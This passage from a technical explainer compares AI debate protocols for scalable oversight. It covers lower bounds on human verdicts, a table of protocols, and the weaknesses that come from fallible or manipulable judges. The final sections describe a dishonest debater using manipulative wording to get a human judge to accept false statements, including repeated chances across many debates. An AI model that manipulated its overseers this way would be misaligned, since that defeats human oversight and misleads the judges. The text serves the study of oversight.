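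Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the judge is asked a different question for each statement at the lowest level, and the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for individual verdicts. To be wrong with a probability of at most ε, whether the claim is true or false, a checker then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ verdicts. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 5%, it needs at least 58. The 191 debates in the table are about three times this minimum.

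The proof compares a true claim with a false one that differs from it in only a few statements. If the checker asks for few verdicts, there is always a small set of statements that it will probably miss and whose falsehood would overturn the conclusion. The checker can't tell the two cases apart unless it happens to ask about one of those statements, even if it sees the entire argument and has an honest Bob to help it.

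The bound counts both the verdicts that Bob predicts and those that the human gives. If Bob could predict every verdict at the lowest level, he could show the judge a false statement straight away, and she would have to judge only once. This is why doubly-efficient debate needs so few human judgments, but Bob has to go through the whole argument himself.

A better protocol would have to use something about human judgment besides individual verdicts. In complexity theory, protocols can achieve much stronger results when they can use the code of the program that answers the questions. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, though some weaker assumption might help.

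### Comparison with ideal debate

| | Ideal debate | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decomposes | First agent, one explanation at a time | Alice, all at once | Alice, one level at a time | Alice, one level at a time |
| Who selects | Second agent | Bob | Alice, after seeing Bob's probabilities | Bob, at random with calculated weights |
| Who or what ends the debate | First agent | Bob, or the end of the procedure | A fixed number of rounds | Depth d, or Bob's objection |
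| What the judge checks | Whether she can verify the final statement | One disputed step | The last sub-claim, for comparison with Bob's estimate | The last sub-claim |
| What the debaters must be able to do | Search every explanation | Carry out the whole procedure | Alice must solve her sub-claims; Bob must estimate well enough that she can't find his errors | Alice must solve her sub-claims; Bob must calculate sensitivity |
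| What an honest defender can expect | A win if the answer is in D | A win, or at least a 60% chance if judgments vary | An average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the argument is stable | A win if the sensitivity is at most ρ |
| What happens to a false answer | A perfect second agent makes the final statement false | It loses, or wins with a probability of at most 40% if judgments vary | It lowers Alice's reward on average | It loses each debate with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ |

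The best protocol depends on the argument. Doubly-efficient debate suits a proof or a contract in which every step matters, as long as Alice can write it all out. FBS debate suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a combination in which a proof assistant checks the mathematical parts of an argument and prover-estimator debate handles the rest. None of the protocols covers an argument that depends on every step and is too long to write out, and these are the arguments on which the unlimited agents of ideal debate have their greatest advantage.

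### A judge who cannot be changed

All three proofs treat human judgment as a fixed oracle, a black box that receives a question and returns an answer, and nothing Alice writes can alter it. In the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for disagreement, the answers vary at random, but their probabilities are fixed.

The proofs also treat the oracle's answer as correct. If manipulative wording leads the judge to accept a false statement, the statement counts as true in the model, and Bob has no lie to expose. So the theorems limit how often Alice can succeed with a claim that the judge's own verdicts would contradict, but they don't address wireheading.

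Even ordinary mistakes by the judge can do considerable damage. If the judge in FBS debate wrongly rejects 1% of true statements, independently each time, an honest Alice has only about a 15% chance of winning all 191 debates. The rules could allow her a few defeats, but distinguishing her from a liar would then take more debates. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges who answer some questions wrongly as an open problem.

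Mistakes can also accumulate during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* examines how debaters learn from verdicts when they don't know in advance how the judge decides. For some problems, a learner that receives only correct verdicts can learn with at most a fixed number of mistakes, say five. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to 5k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answer after each attempt, being told k wrong answers adds only about k mistakes in the long run.

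The protocols reduce how much the judge has to read, since she sees only one step or sub-claim and whatever she needs to understand it. But Alice still writes that text. If the same person judges all 191 debates, Alice has 191 opportunities to manipulate her, and one success could affect all later verdicts. Using a different judge for each debate would stop a delusion from carrying over, though wording that manipulates most people would still manipulate most of the judges.
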